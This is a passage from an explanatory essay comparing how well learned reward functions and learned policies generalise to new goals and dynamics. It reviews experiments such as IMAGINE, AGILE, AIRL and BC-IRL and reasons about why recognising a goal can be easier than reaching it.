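4. The reward function scores the attempt, and if it generalises well, it returns 1 when the tree has grown and 0 when it hasn't. Only attempts with water can earn the reward.
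5. DDPG updates the critic and the policy. The critic comes to predict more reward for carrying water to the tree than for carrying food, and the policy shifts accordingly.

The policy can learn this way even if R makes mistakes. Suppose R accepts 70% of trees that have grown and 10% of those that have not. Bringing water then earns an average reward of 0.7 and bringing food earns 0.1, so the policy still learns to bring water. If R accepted both outcomes equally often, training would not push the policy towards water. The shift to water is therefore evidence that R could distinguish grown plants from others in the agent's own attempts, though it doesn't show how accurately.

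Colas and colleagues found an average success rate across all held-out goals of 0.51 without imagined goals and 0.76 with them. A difference this large would be very unlikely if imagined goals had no effect (p = 0.000048).

They also ran several controls to find out which feature of the imagined goals caused the improvement. Agents that practised random strings of words did not improve, so added variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Agents that imagined more meaningless sentences alongside the useful ones did not do significantly better than agents without imagination, probably because they wasted practice time on the meaningless ones. Even the normal method produces a good deal of nonsense. Of its 136 new sentences, 56 are held-out goals, and the rest include "go bottom top" and "grow red lamp". In the early version of the study, agents with a goal of growing furniture brought it food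 or water 35% of the time.

In another control, agents imagined only about half as many of the held-out goals. They still improved, and they did about as well on plant-growing goals they had not imagined as on those they had. Practising "grow green tree" evidently also makes an agent better at growing a cactus, so some of the improvement is policy zero-shot generalisation from plants the agent has practised growing to plants it hasn't.

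Perhaps the most informative control gave agents an ideal list of imagined goals, consisting of exactly the 64 held-out goals. The list included the eight flower goals, which the normal method can't imagine because it can't produce a word that the partner never uses. These agents did no better than agents with normal imagination, although mastering the flower goals would have raised their average by up to 8/64, or about 0.13. The lack of improvement is what one would expect if an agent can't improve at a goal that its reward function can't evaluate correctly, but Colas and colleagues don't draw that conclusion from this comparison.

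The agent also needed little feedback. When the partner was present for a random 10% of episodes, agents with imagination did about as well on held-out goals as agents without imagination whose partner was always present. When the partner was present for only the first 10% of episodes, agents with imagination did significantly better than those without it whose partner was always present. These results are less certain because there were only five agents per condition, but they suggest that the reward function learned enough early on to supervise most of the training by itself.

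Imagination did not improve Colas and colleagues' "flat" policy, which processes the whole scene at once. It succeeded on 0.17 of held-out goals without imagination and 0.15 with it (p = 0.66). But this policy was a weak learner in general, reaching only 0.40 on training goals, compared with 0.95 for the object-by-object policy. The comparison shows that behavioural adaptation needs a reasonably capable policy, even when the reward function is good. It leaves open whether the object-by-object design is necessary, because another design that did well on training goals might have adapted too.

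### Where the average comes from

The rise from 0.51 to 0.76 probably comes almost entirely from goals that involve growing plants, rather than from a broad improvement. This is inferred from the list of held-out goals, not from a calculation that Colas and colleagues report.

Their list contains 44 goals of type 5. (The text gives 48, apparently because it includes four "grow flower" goals that the list places under type 2.) Suppose that an agent without imagination always succeeds on the 12 goals of types 1, 3 and 4, never succeeds on the eight flower goals, and succeeds half the time on the 44 plant goals. Its average is

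(12 × 1 + 8 × 0 + 44 × 0.5) / 64 = 34/64 ≈ 0.53

which is close to the reported 0.51. If the other types stay the same, an average of 0.76 requires a success rate on plant goals of

(0.76 × 64 − 12) / 44 ≈ 0.83

So the headline result is roughly equivalent to an agent improving from growing plants half the time to five times out of six. If each of the five types counted equally, the same improvement would raise the average only from 0.70 to 0.77.

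None of this makes the result wrong, but the 44 plant goals should count as closer to one example than 44 as evidence that a reward function can generalise where a policy does not. An agent that has learned that plants need water can solve nearly all of them.

### Was there food in the scene?

The argument that no policy could do better than 0.5 on plant goals without practice assumes that the agent can choose between food and water. But according to the paper's description of the partner, a scene for growing a plant contains the plant, some water and one random object. If all 32 object types are equally likely, the random object is food in about 3% of scenes.

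In the other 97%, an agent that brings whatever supply it finds will bring water and succeed. Its success rate on plant goals would be about 0.98, and its average over all held-out goals would be about 0.86 by the same reconstruction. Agents without imagination scored 0.51.

Perhaps the test scenes did not follow the rule. In the early version of the study, Colas and colleagues attribute the difficulty of plant goals to the presence of both water and food, and they say the agent chooses equally "when both are available". The measured behaviour also suggests that both were present, since an agent can't bring food as often as water if food is almost never there. It seems likely that the test scenes usually contained both supplies and that the 0.5 ceiling is real.

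If they didn't, the low success rate would need a different explanation. The agent might have been failing to bring anything to the plant in many episodes, and practice might have taught it to complete the delivery rather than to choose water. R would still have provided the useful rewards, but the explanation based on changed dynamics would be much weaker. Anyone building on the result should check how the test scenes were generated, using the code that Colas and colleagues have released.

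Colas and colleagues write that agents are "never told they could grow plants". However, the grammar includes goals such as "grow any red thing", which are not held out and which growing a red plant seems to satisfy. If the partner's program counts plants as things, an agent that happened to water a red plant would be told that it had grown a red thing. R's training examples would then have included grown plants as successes, though under a different description. "Grow red plant" would still be a new goal, but easier to recognise than the paper suggests.

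### How accurate was the reward function?

The best-documented scores for the reward function come from a separate test without reinforcement learning. Colas and colleagues trained the function on the final states of a competent agent's episodes but scored it on states from any point in other episodes.

| Design of the reward function | F1 on training goals | F1 on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Object by object | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
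| Whole scene at once | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

The object-by-object design is clearly better, and Colas and colleagues concluded that the other design was too inaccurate, even on training goals, to train a policy. But 0.64 is well below 0.98, and the standard deviation of 0.22 means some trained copies performed far better than others.

The flower goals can't account for all of the drop. If R had scored 0 on those eight goals and 1 on the other 56, its average would have been 0.88. Its actual average was 0.64, so it averaged at most about 0.73 on the 56 goals without flowers.

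Karch and colleagues also trained a slightly different version of R on the same kind of trajectories, using only "grasp" goals, and its results hint at where the rest of the loss lies. It scored 0.94 on eleven held-out goals of types 1, 3 and 4. If the original R did equally well on those three types and scored 0 on the flower goals, its F1 on plant goals would have to be about 0.67 to give an average of 0.64. This estimate is rough because it combines two different models, but it suggests that in this test the reward function was noticeably worse at judging whether a plant had grown than whether the agent was holding a red tree.

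An F1 of 0.67 might mean that R often misjudged plants, or only that the trajectories contained few grown plants, which alone would lower the F1.

The results for R while it trained alongside the policy are more favourable, but Colas and colleagues present them as curves for each type, not exact figures. They describe R's zero-shot generalisation after 25,000 episodes as good on four of the five types. Karch and colleagues, who made the same pair of measurements a few months earlier, thought the reward function seemed to generalise less well than the policy, especially on types 1 and 4. Such an agent could pick up a red tree without reliably recognising that it had done so, which would be the opposite of the pattern on plant goals.

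Such an agent is quite possible. Without imagination, the agent never practises "grasp red tree", so R never scores the policy on that goal and R's errors there can't harm the policy. The policy only needs what it has learned from other goals and a language encoder that represents "red" and "tree" sensibly.

However, it is doubtful that Karch and colleagues found such a case, because they compared F1 directly with success rate, and the F1 scores came from a separately trained policy's trajectories, a limitation both papers acknowledge. The 0.94 score in the separate test shows that this kind of reward function can learn to judge types 1 and 4 well when trained on suitable data.

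For plant goals, behavioural adaptation is better evidence than any of the F1 scores because it depends on how R judged the agent's actual attempts, which the F1 scores leave uncertain. There is no equivalent evidence for types 1, 3 and 4, because the policy already succeeded on them and had little room to improve.

### More objects and relations between objects

Karch and colleagues also tested the policy with more objects per scene than the three used in training. With up to ten objects, it still did reasonably well on training goals, but its success on held-out goals fell quickly.

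They expected the reward function to be more robust because it combines information about objects differently from the policy. The policy adds up a contribution from every object, so each extra object changes the sum that its last network receives, and with ten objects that sum may be unlike anything in training. The reward function only checks whether any object satisfies the goal, so adding a sofa to the scene doesn't change the score of the red tree.

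This argument was theoretical, and the experiment measured only the policy. The argument also depends on R being accurate about each object. Suppose R wrongly accepts an irrelevant object 2% of the time, independently for each one. It would then give a false positive in 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, of scenes with three irrelevant objects, and in about 18% of scenes with ten. A crowded scene would disrupt the reward function less than the policy, but each added irrelevant object would make a false positive more likely.

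R evaluates each object separately, so it also can't detect a relation between two objects. Karch and colleagues therefore built a version that examines every pair of objects and returns 1 if any pair satisfies the goal. They tested it on goals such as "grasp any right_of dog thing", which the agent achieves by grasping something that was to the right of a dog at the start of the episode. On these relational goals, the F1 was 0.92 for training goals and 0.97 for held-out goals. There were only two held-out goals, so the higher score on them isn't a sign of unusually good generalisation. Karch and colleagues scored only the reward function on these goals, so the result doesn't show whether a policy could have achieved them.

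All of these reward functions had an easier task than a robot's would have, because the state describes every object in exact numbers. To judge "grow red tree", R only has to find the red tree and check whether its change in size is above zero. The policy gets the same exact description, but it still has to find a supply, pick it up and carry it to the tree. With a camera instead, the reward function would have to recognise the tree and estimate how much it had grown, possibly from a different angle or with the gripper in the way. Colas and colleagues suggest combining IMAGINE with methods that learn to pick out objects from images. In such a system, misidentifying an object could cause errors in both the policy and the reward function at once, much as the word "flower" did in Playground.

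## Does a learned reward transfer to new settings better than a learned policy?

In IMAGINE, the policy and the reward function clearly differed on only one type of goal, growing plants. Other researchers have tested more directly whether a learned reward transfers better than a learned policy, by training both in one setting, moving them to another and comparing the results. Most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2023 and use small networks in simulated worlds.

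To test a policy's transfer, the experimenter runs it in the new setting and records its performance. A reward function can't act, so the experimenter has to use it to train or compute a policy for the new setting, then record that policy's performance. This second policy therefore benefits from training or planning in the new setting, which the original policy does not get. In effect, these experiments compare behavioural adaptation with zero-shot policy generalisation, and they rarely measure the accuracy of the reward function itself.

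### Red squares that no longer move

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, used a method called AGILE to train an agent to follow instructions in a 5 × 5 grid of coloured blocks. The agent can walk around, pick up a block and drop it elsewhere. A typical instruction is to put a red circle directly above a blue square, and there are 990 of this kind.

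AGILE's reward function is a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell two sets of examples apart. The first set comes from a fixed dataset and pairs instructions with images of states that fulfil them. The second pairs instructions with states that the policy reached while attempting them. The discriminator outputs D(c, s), the estimated probability that the pair of instruction c and state s belongs to the first set. The policy receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) > 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

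This labelling treats every state the policy reaches as a failure, even when the policy has succeeded. Such false negatives are rare at first but become common as the policy improves, and the discriminator then learns to reject correct states. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore sort the policy's states by D, discard the highest-scoring 75%, and use only the rest as examples of failure. When they discarded fewer, the policy learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

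The policy and the discriminator have similar designs but share no parameters, so they can't both fail because of an error in a shared language encoder. That may have happened in IMAGINE.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested new goals by keeping 10% of the instructions out of training. The agent did as well on these as on the training instructions, so the policy generalised well zero-shot and there was no room for the reward function to do better. The test was also fairly easy. Every word was familiar, and some held-out instructions may have had an equivalent in training, because some instructions express the same goal in different words. For example, standing to the east of a square is the same as having the square to one's west.

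In the more informative test, Bahdanau and colleagues changed the dynamics by making all red squares immovable. Almost every instruction was still achievable. For example, the agent could no longer carry a red square to a blue circle, but it could carry the circle to the square. On instructions that mention a red square, the success rate fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the discriminator and used its rewards to train the policy further, which raised the success rate to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the loss.

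They concluded that knowledge of what to achieve generalises better than knowledge of how to achieve it. But they measured the discriminator's accuracy directly only under the original physics, where it peaked at 99.5%. They inferred its accuracy under the new physics from the policy's recovery.

The inference is reasonable, since the policy could hardly have improved this much on rewards unrelated to the true criterion. But the experiment was a mild test of the discriminator. Although the policy had to find different solutions when some blocks were fixed in place, every state the agent could reach was already possible under the old physics, so the discriminator was still judging familiar kinds of image.

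The success rate may have stopped at 69.3% because the discriminator made errors, the policy needed more training, or a few instructions had become impossible. Training the same policy on the true criterion, as in a substitution test, would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Commands in unfamiliar houses

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) compared a reward function with a policy in simulated houses. Commands took the form "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed". The agent received four small images of its surroundings, one for each compass direction, with every pixel labelled by object type.

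The reward function comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The function is language-conditioned, meaning that one network takes the command as an input and serves all the tasks.

1. The algorithm selects a house and a command, for which it has ten demonstrations.
2. An exact planner computes the best policy for the current reward function.
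3. The algorithm compares how often the demonstrations and the planned policy visit each state and take each action there.
4. It raises the reward where the demonstrations go more often and lowers it where the planned policy goes more often.

The last step changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_plan(s, a)) × ∇r(s, a)

where ρ is the frequency of taking action a in state s, and ∇r is the direction in which θ would have to change to increase the reward there. Once the two sets of frequencies match, the sum is zero and learning stops. The planner needs a full map of each training house, but the finished reward function needs only the images, the action and the command.

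Fu and colleagues trained the comparison policy by *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. They gave the network nearly the same design as the reward function and trained it on an optimal policy's exact action probabilities.

Fu and colleagues used two test sets: 236 tasks with new combinations of objects and places in the training houses, and 173 tasks in houses absent from training. The table also includes results for DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a map, and for a second reward function that they fitted directly to the true reward.

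| | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward from demonstrations, exact planner | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward from demonstrations, DQN | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Reward fitted to true reward, exact planner | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Reward fitted to true reward, DQN | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |

With an exact planner, the reward learned from demonstrations did far better in new houses than the cloned policy. The cloned policy was already weak on training tasks, so its low score in new houses may have little to do with transfer. Dividing each method's success in new houses by its training success partly accounts for this. The cloned policy kept 21% of its training success (8.5/40.3), while the learned reward kept 54% (36.4/66.9).

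These shares can mislead when an agent does poorly in training. Fu and colleagues also ran a version of AGILE that kept 84% of its training success in new houses, but it had solved only 18% of the training tasks. The "go to" commands give a more convincing comparison because the cloned policy and the learned reward had similar success rates on the training tasks, 61.6% and 69.7%. In new houses these rates fell to 17.2% and 39.4%, so the cloned policy's lower success in training doesn't explain the whole difference.

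The more serious objection is that only the reward-based agent is allowed to plan in the test house. The exact planner has a complete map and can evaluate the reward function everywhere before the agent takes a step. The cloned policy has only the images from its current position. If the cup is in another room, those images may not show which door to take, so the policy could fail even if it recognised cups perfectly. Much of the gap between 8.5% and 36.4% could come from the planner's access to the map.

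The DQN results support this objection. Without the map, the learned reward led to success in 8.0% of tasks in new houses, about the same as the cloned policy. But DQN also failed with the reward fitted to the true reward, because random exploration hardly ever reached a goal. The low score is therefore weak evidence of whether the reward learned from demonstrations was accurate.

Fu and colleagues then made exploration easier by adding potential shaping based on the optimal value function, which again requires the map. In new houses, DQN now succeeded 57.5% of the time with the fitted reward but only 14.9% with the reward from demonstrations. They suggest that the reward from demonstrations was noisier. Small errors need not affect a planner if the reward at the goal is large enough, but they will mislead a learner that has not yet found the goal. The reward from demonstrations also had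 a more systematic fault, in that it rewarded the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be the better choice when an agent can't train in the new environment because training would take too long or be unsafe. For a robot that has to work in a new house immediately, the relevant comparison would give the agent with a learned policy and the agent with a learned reward the same map of the house, or give neither a map.

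### When a reward encodes the old dynamics

A reward that does well in training may not transfer. A discriminator trained with the exact planner in the same houses also reached 66.9% on training tasks, but only 28.3% in new houses. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and some depend on the dynamics in which the expert gave the demonstrations.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction where turning left leads to a corridor with the goal at its end, and turning right leads to a dead end. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value is then 1 in the corridor, 0.9 at the junction and 0 in the dead end. If these values are used as the potential Φ, potential shaping adds 0.9 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′.

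| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, from junction to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Right, from junction to dead end | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Forward, from corridor to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |

Under both rewards, the best choice is to turn left. Suppose a reward function has learned the shaped rewards for each state and action, and the corridor and the dead end then swap places. Turning right now leads to the goal but still earns −0.9, while turning left leads to the dead end and still earns 0. Even a perfect planner would turn left, because the reward function in effect encodes the expert's original choice.

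Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics considered. They prove that a reward can be disentangled for all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. They also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, and a learned state-only reward explains the expert's behaviour in the training environment, then the two rewards differ by at most a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

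The converse requires the training dynamics to meet a condition called *decomposability*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and chains of these links must connect all states. At the junction, a state-only reward is the same whichever way the agent turns, so shaping can produce such a reward only if Φ is the same in the corridor and the dead end. When chains of links connect all states, Φ must be the same everywhere, so shaping adds only a harmless constant to the reward.

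The reward functions in IMAGINE and AGILE never receive the action, so they can't make the error in the example. But as *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes, the method assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state. A task that penalises the energy spent on each action, for example, meets this assumption only if the state records that energy.

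Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, puts the theory into practice with a discriminator that learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the policy's. Its learned part has the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward and h absorbs any shaping. Only g moves to the new environment. There, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy on it.

Fu, Luo and Levine compared learned rewards with learned policies in two environments whose dynamics changed between training and testing. In a small maze, the agent had to go round the left side of a wall in training and round the right side at test time. Only the state-only version of AIRL produced policies that reached the goal consistently. A copied policy and rewards that depended on the action both sent the agent along the old route, which was now blocked.

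The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that learns to run forwards. Its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for the test. The copied policy came from *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which also uses a discriminator but isn't designed to recover a reusable reward.

| What the new ant used | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Copied GAIL policy | −58.8 |
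| New policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy was nearly optimal on the undamaged ant but failed to move the damaged one forward. When trained on the AIRL reward, the damaged ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. The same learning algorithm scored more than twice as high when trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was missing information that was important for the task.

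The theorem also assumes that the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour exactly, but a trained network may explain it only approximately. The two bad rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze also came from AIRL.

### A reward that gives no directions

An agent can also face new starting positions or new goals while the dynamics stay the same. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that existing inverse reinforcement learning methods transfer poorly in this case because they give high rewards only near the demonstrations.

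They illustrated this with a point that has to move to the centre of a square. Four demonstrations approached the centre from the corners, and AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. New policies trained from other starting positions ended at an average distance of 0.53 from the goal. With three times as much training, the distance fell to 0.08. The reward was highest near the centre, but it didn't indicate which way to move from far away. A bad result in a transfer experiment can therefore mean that the learned reward provides too little guidance during training, rather than that it favours the wrong outcome.

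Their own method, BC-IRL, repeatedly improves the policy a little using the current reward, then measures how closely the new policy's actions match the expert's. It changes the reward so that the next improvement will bring them closer. The policy explores as it learns, so the reward also has to be useful away from the demonstrations. In the square, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose steadily towards the centre from all sides, and the final distance was 0.04.

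Szot and colleagues then compared transferring the reward, the policy or both on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The training goals lay in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the test goals in larger cubes. The training cube covers about half of the smallest test cube but only 5% of the largest.

| Method | What they transferred | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | Reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
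| BC-IRL | Policy | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| BC-IRL | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| AIRL | Reward | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| AIRL | Policy | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| AIRL | Both | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Behavioural cloning | Policy | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The numbers are success rates, averaged over three training runs. "Reward" means training a new policy from scratch in the test setting, "Policy" means running the old policy unchanged, and "Both" means training the old policy further on the transferred reward.

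For BC-IRL, transferring the reward worked better than transferring the policy in every cube. Adding the old policy made little difference. The results in the largest cube, 0.80 and 0.76, are effectively the same because the standard deviation was about 0.15.

AIRL's reward was also better than its policy in the two smaller cubes, but not in the largest. In a second set of figures from the same study, its reward scored 0.38 there, the same as the policy. When Szot and colleagues excluded the training region from the largest cube, the reward scored 0.34 and the policy 0.42. So the extra practice that comes with transferring a reward doesn't guarantee an advantage, because the reward also has to be informative in the new region.

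Using both can be worse than using either alone. In the smallest cube, again without the training region, AIRL's reward alone gave 0.98 and its policy alone gave 0.74, but training that policy further on that reward gave only 0.05. Szot and colleagues do not explain this drop, but it shows at least that a good reward does not improve an existing policy under every training procedure.

### Comparisons from 2026

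*Reward as Observation* (2026) tests how well policies cope with a change in what the agent observes, using Cartpole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. One policy takes the state as its input, and another takes the reward. In the new setting, the agent receives only images, so a separate network has to estimate each policy's input. The policy that takes the reward scored 735, down from 836 in the original setting. The policy that takes the state scored 189, about the same as acting at random.

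Estimating one number from an image was evidently easier than recovering the whole state. But each estimator trained on 100,000 samples from the new setting, so the result isn't zero-shot reward generalisation. It suggests that a reward function may need less new data than a policy's state estimator, at least in a task this simple.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compare learned rewards and policies more directly in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and find that the reward doesn't always transfer better. They generated sets of small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. The worlds in a set share one reward but differ in their dynamics. An expert gave 100 demonstrations, either all in one world or spread over a set of ten. They then tested each method under 1,000 new dynamics, computing the optimal policy for the learned reward in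 every test world but applying each copied policy unchanged.

Each score is the method's loss compared with the best possible policy, multiplied by 100, in the test world where the method did worst, so lower is better. The ten training worlds in an evenly diverse set all differ from each other to a similar degree, while some of those in an unevenly diverse set are much more alike than others.

| What the method learned | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
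|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, one training world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one training world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust copied policy, several worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, each world in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, worlds chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one world, the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy, even with an exact planner optimising that reward in every test world. As in the junction example, the demonstrations fit other rewards as well as the true one, and some of those rewards lead to bad choices in other worlds. Planning can't correct this error, because even an exact planner optimises whatever reward it is given.

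In the evenly diverse set, demonstrations from several worlds reduced the loss by about two-thirds for cloned policies and by more than four-fifths for learned rewards. Varied demonstrations mattered much more than whether the method learned a reward or a policy. In the unevenly diverse set, a reward learned from each world in turn was barely better than a policy cloned from one world. The learned reward had a clear advantage only when the algorithm chose which worlds to use.

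That algorithm estimates which world's demonstrations would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward, and selects that world for the next demonstration. Villin and colleagues prove that the remaining loss in a new world has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from features of the reward that matter in the new world but don't affect the expert's behaviour in any training world, so more demonstrations from those worlds can't reduce it.

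Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual procedure, inferring the reward first and then planning with it, also passes any remaining errors in the reward directly into planning. They propose solving both problems together, which cancels the main effect of small errors. They do not compare reward transfer with policy transfer.

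Villin and colleagues' experiments are limited to worlds small enough for exact planning, and a worst-case score may rank methods differently from an average. But they give a clear example of what a reward can capture that a policy can't. In a second experiment, the algorithm chose among 100 random mazes and often picked ones in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert moves at random. The algorithm can infer from this that the squares within reach are all worth the same, while a policy that copied the demonstration would learn only to move at random.

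## Why can a reward function recognise a goal that the policy cannot reach?

When Bahdanau and colleagues designed AGILE, they assumed that knowing what an instruction requires would generalise better than knowing how to carry it out. Their test with immovable red squares supported this assumption, but the assumption doesn't explain why the difference exists. There are at least four possible reasons. A change in the dynamics may affect only the policy, reaching a goal may take many decisions while recognising it takes one, the reward function may have more labels to learn from, and finding a solution may take more computation than checking one. Each would lead to a gap under different conditions, but none guarantees one.

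### The test for success does not depend on the route

The idea predates AGILE. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the bottom left square of a three-by-three grid and its goal is the bottom right square. The reward function is 1 in the goal square and 0 everywhere else. The policy needs an action for each of the other eight squares, such as "right" in the left and middle columns and "down" in the right-hand column.

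| Change | Squares where the old action is wrong | Squares where the old reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wall fills the bottom middle square | 1 | 0 |
| Every command moves the agent the opposite way | 8 | 0 |

With the wall in place, the policy chooses the wrong action only in the starting square, but that one error keeps the agent pushing against the wall until the episode ends.

In general, let S_g be the set of states that achieve goal g. The reward function and the best policy π* are then

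R(s, g) = 1 if s is in S_g, and 0 otherwise

π*(s, g) = the action a that maximises Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′, g) + γV*(s′, g)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, γ is the discount factor, and V* is the discounted reward that the best policy can still collect from s′. The dynamics, p, appear only in the second line. They enter it directly and also through V*, since future rewards depend on them.

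Fu and colleagues make the same argument using the command "go to the fruit bowl". A detector that recognises fruit bowls in the agent's images could serve as the reward function in any house, while a policy needs a different plan for each house.

The argument applies only to a correct reward function. A reward that merely fits the observed behaviour may not transfer, as in the example of the junction. Ng and Russell describe the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

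The argument also gives no reason to expect a gap when the goal is new but the dynamics are the same. This fits the evidence fairly well, since the clear gap in IMAGINE appeared when the goal was to grow plants, where the required supply had changed.

### One judgement against many actions

Even when the dynamics stay the same, the policy has to make many decisions, while the reward function may have to make only one. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the policy gets each step right with probability 0.95. If the mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the attempt, the policy succeeds with probability

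0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a policy gets 95% of its steps right, a reward function with the same accuracy judges the final state correctly 95% of the time. The policy would have to get 99.7% of its steps right to succeed that often.

Compounding errors also magnify the effect of an unfamiliar goal. Suppose the policy must make 20 correct decisions in a row to reach a goal, while the reward function makes a single decision about whether the goal has been reached. Both get 0.5% of their decisions wrong on familiar goals and 5% on unfamiliar ones. The reward function's accuracy falls from 99.5% to 95%, but the policy's success rate falls from 90% to 36%. These results would suggest that only the reward function had generalised, even though the error rate per decision rose equally for both.

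The chance of success falls much less if the agent can correct its mistakes. If the agent needs 20 right steps and a wrong step only wastes time, allowing two extra steps raises its chance of success from 36% to 91%, and allowing five raises it to 99.9%. This applies to mistakes that can be undone, as a robot can usually go back after a wrong turn, but not to mistakes like dropping a glass.

Another experiment by Bahdanau and colleagues fits this pattern. The agent had to arrange four blocks of one colour into a shape, such as an L, and the researchers judged 200 final states by eye. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes when the grid held only those four blocks, but in 24% when it also held four blocks of another colour. In the crowded grids, it tended to build towards the right shape, but the other blocks got in its way and it could not recover. But the researchers did not report the discriminator's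 accuracy in the crowded grids, so its errors may also have contributed.

The reward function loses this advantage if it has to classify every state in an episode. AGILE gives a reward at every step where the discriminator accepts the state. If a reward function has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the state at each step of a failed episode, independently of the other steps, it will give at least one false positive in 64% of failed 20-step episodes.

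Judging whether a goal has been reached can be harder than choosing the next action. The reward function needs the positions of all four blocks to determine whether they form an L, while the policy's next move may depend only on where the nearest block is.

### One outcome gives many labels

The reward function can also learn more from each episode. In Playground, a single final state gives it a label for every goal the agent knows, showing whether that goal was achieved. In the 1,200 episodes between two updates, an agent that knows all 192 training goals collects 1,200 × 192 = 230,400 labels. The "not achieved" labels are reliable only because, as Colas and colleagues specify, the partner by default mentions every training goal the agent has achieved. If the partner didn't mention that the agent had grasped a red cat, the reward function would learn that holding a red cat does not count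 as grasping one.

The policy learns much less about a goal that it never reaches. Every attempt earns a reward of 0, so the rewards don't favour one action over another. Success by luck becomes very unlikely as tasks get longer. With four actions, as in Fu and colleagues' houses, an agent that acts at random will produce a particular sequence of ten actions about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

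Even after a success, the learning algorithm has to determine which of the policy's actions led to the outcome, a problem called *credit assignment*. Someone can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves won it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose training agents on rewards learned from a user's feedback. One advantage they cite is that the user only has to evaluate outcomes, which leaves credit assignment to the agent.

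Two things reduce the difference in supervision between the policy and the reward function. Hindsight relabelling lets the policy learn from failed attempts too. And if nobody ever achieves a goal, all the reward function's labels for that goal are failures, so it may learn to return 0.

The reward function benefits most when its examples of success come from somewhere other than the policy. In AGILE, they come from a fixed dataset of finished arrangements, with no record of how to build them. A person could supply such examples by labelling photographs, but AGILE needed many of them. On instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square, the agent reached a 60% success rate with 8,000 examples, and its best results required more than 100,000.

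Neither the policy nor the reward function has labels for a held-out goal, so the extra supervision can help only indirectly, by improving how the reward function represents the words and objects that the new goal shares with old ones.

### Checking a solution and finding one

A policy could have plenty of data, know the dynamics and execute every action correctly, and still fail because working out what to do takes too much computation. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives Sudoku as an example. A puzzle can take a long time to solve, but checking a completed grid is trivial.

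Feng and Zhong (2023) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*. They ask how complex a circuit or neural network must be to represent the reward function, the optimal policy and the optimal value function exactly.

Their main example uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "u₁ or not u₂ or u₃". The problem is to decide whether any way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true. Feng and Zhong turn it into an environment for an agent:

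1. The agent receives a formula with n variables and n clauses. All the variables start as false.
2. It either gives up, which earns it 0.5 at the end of the episode, or decides to try.
3. If it tries, it sets each variable in turn to true or false.
4. It then earns 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

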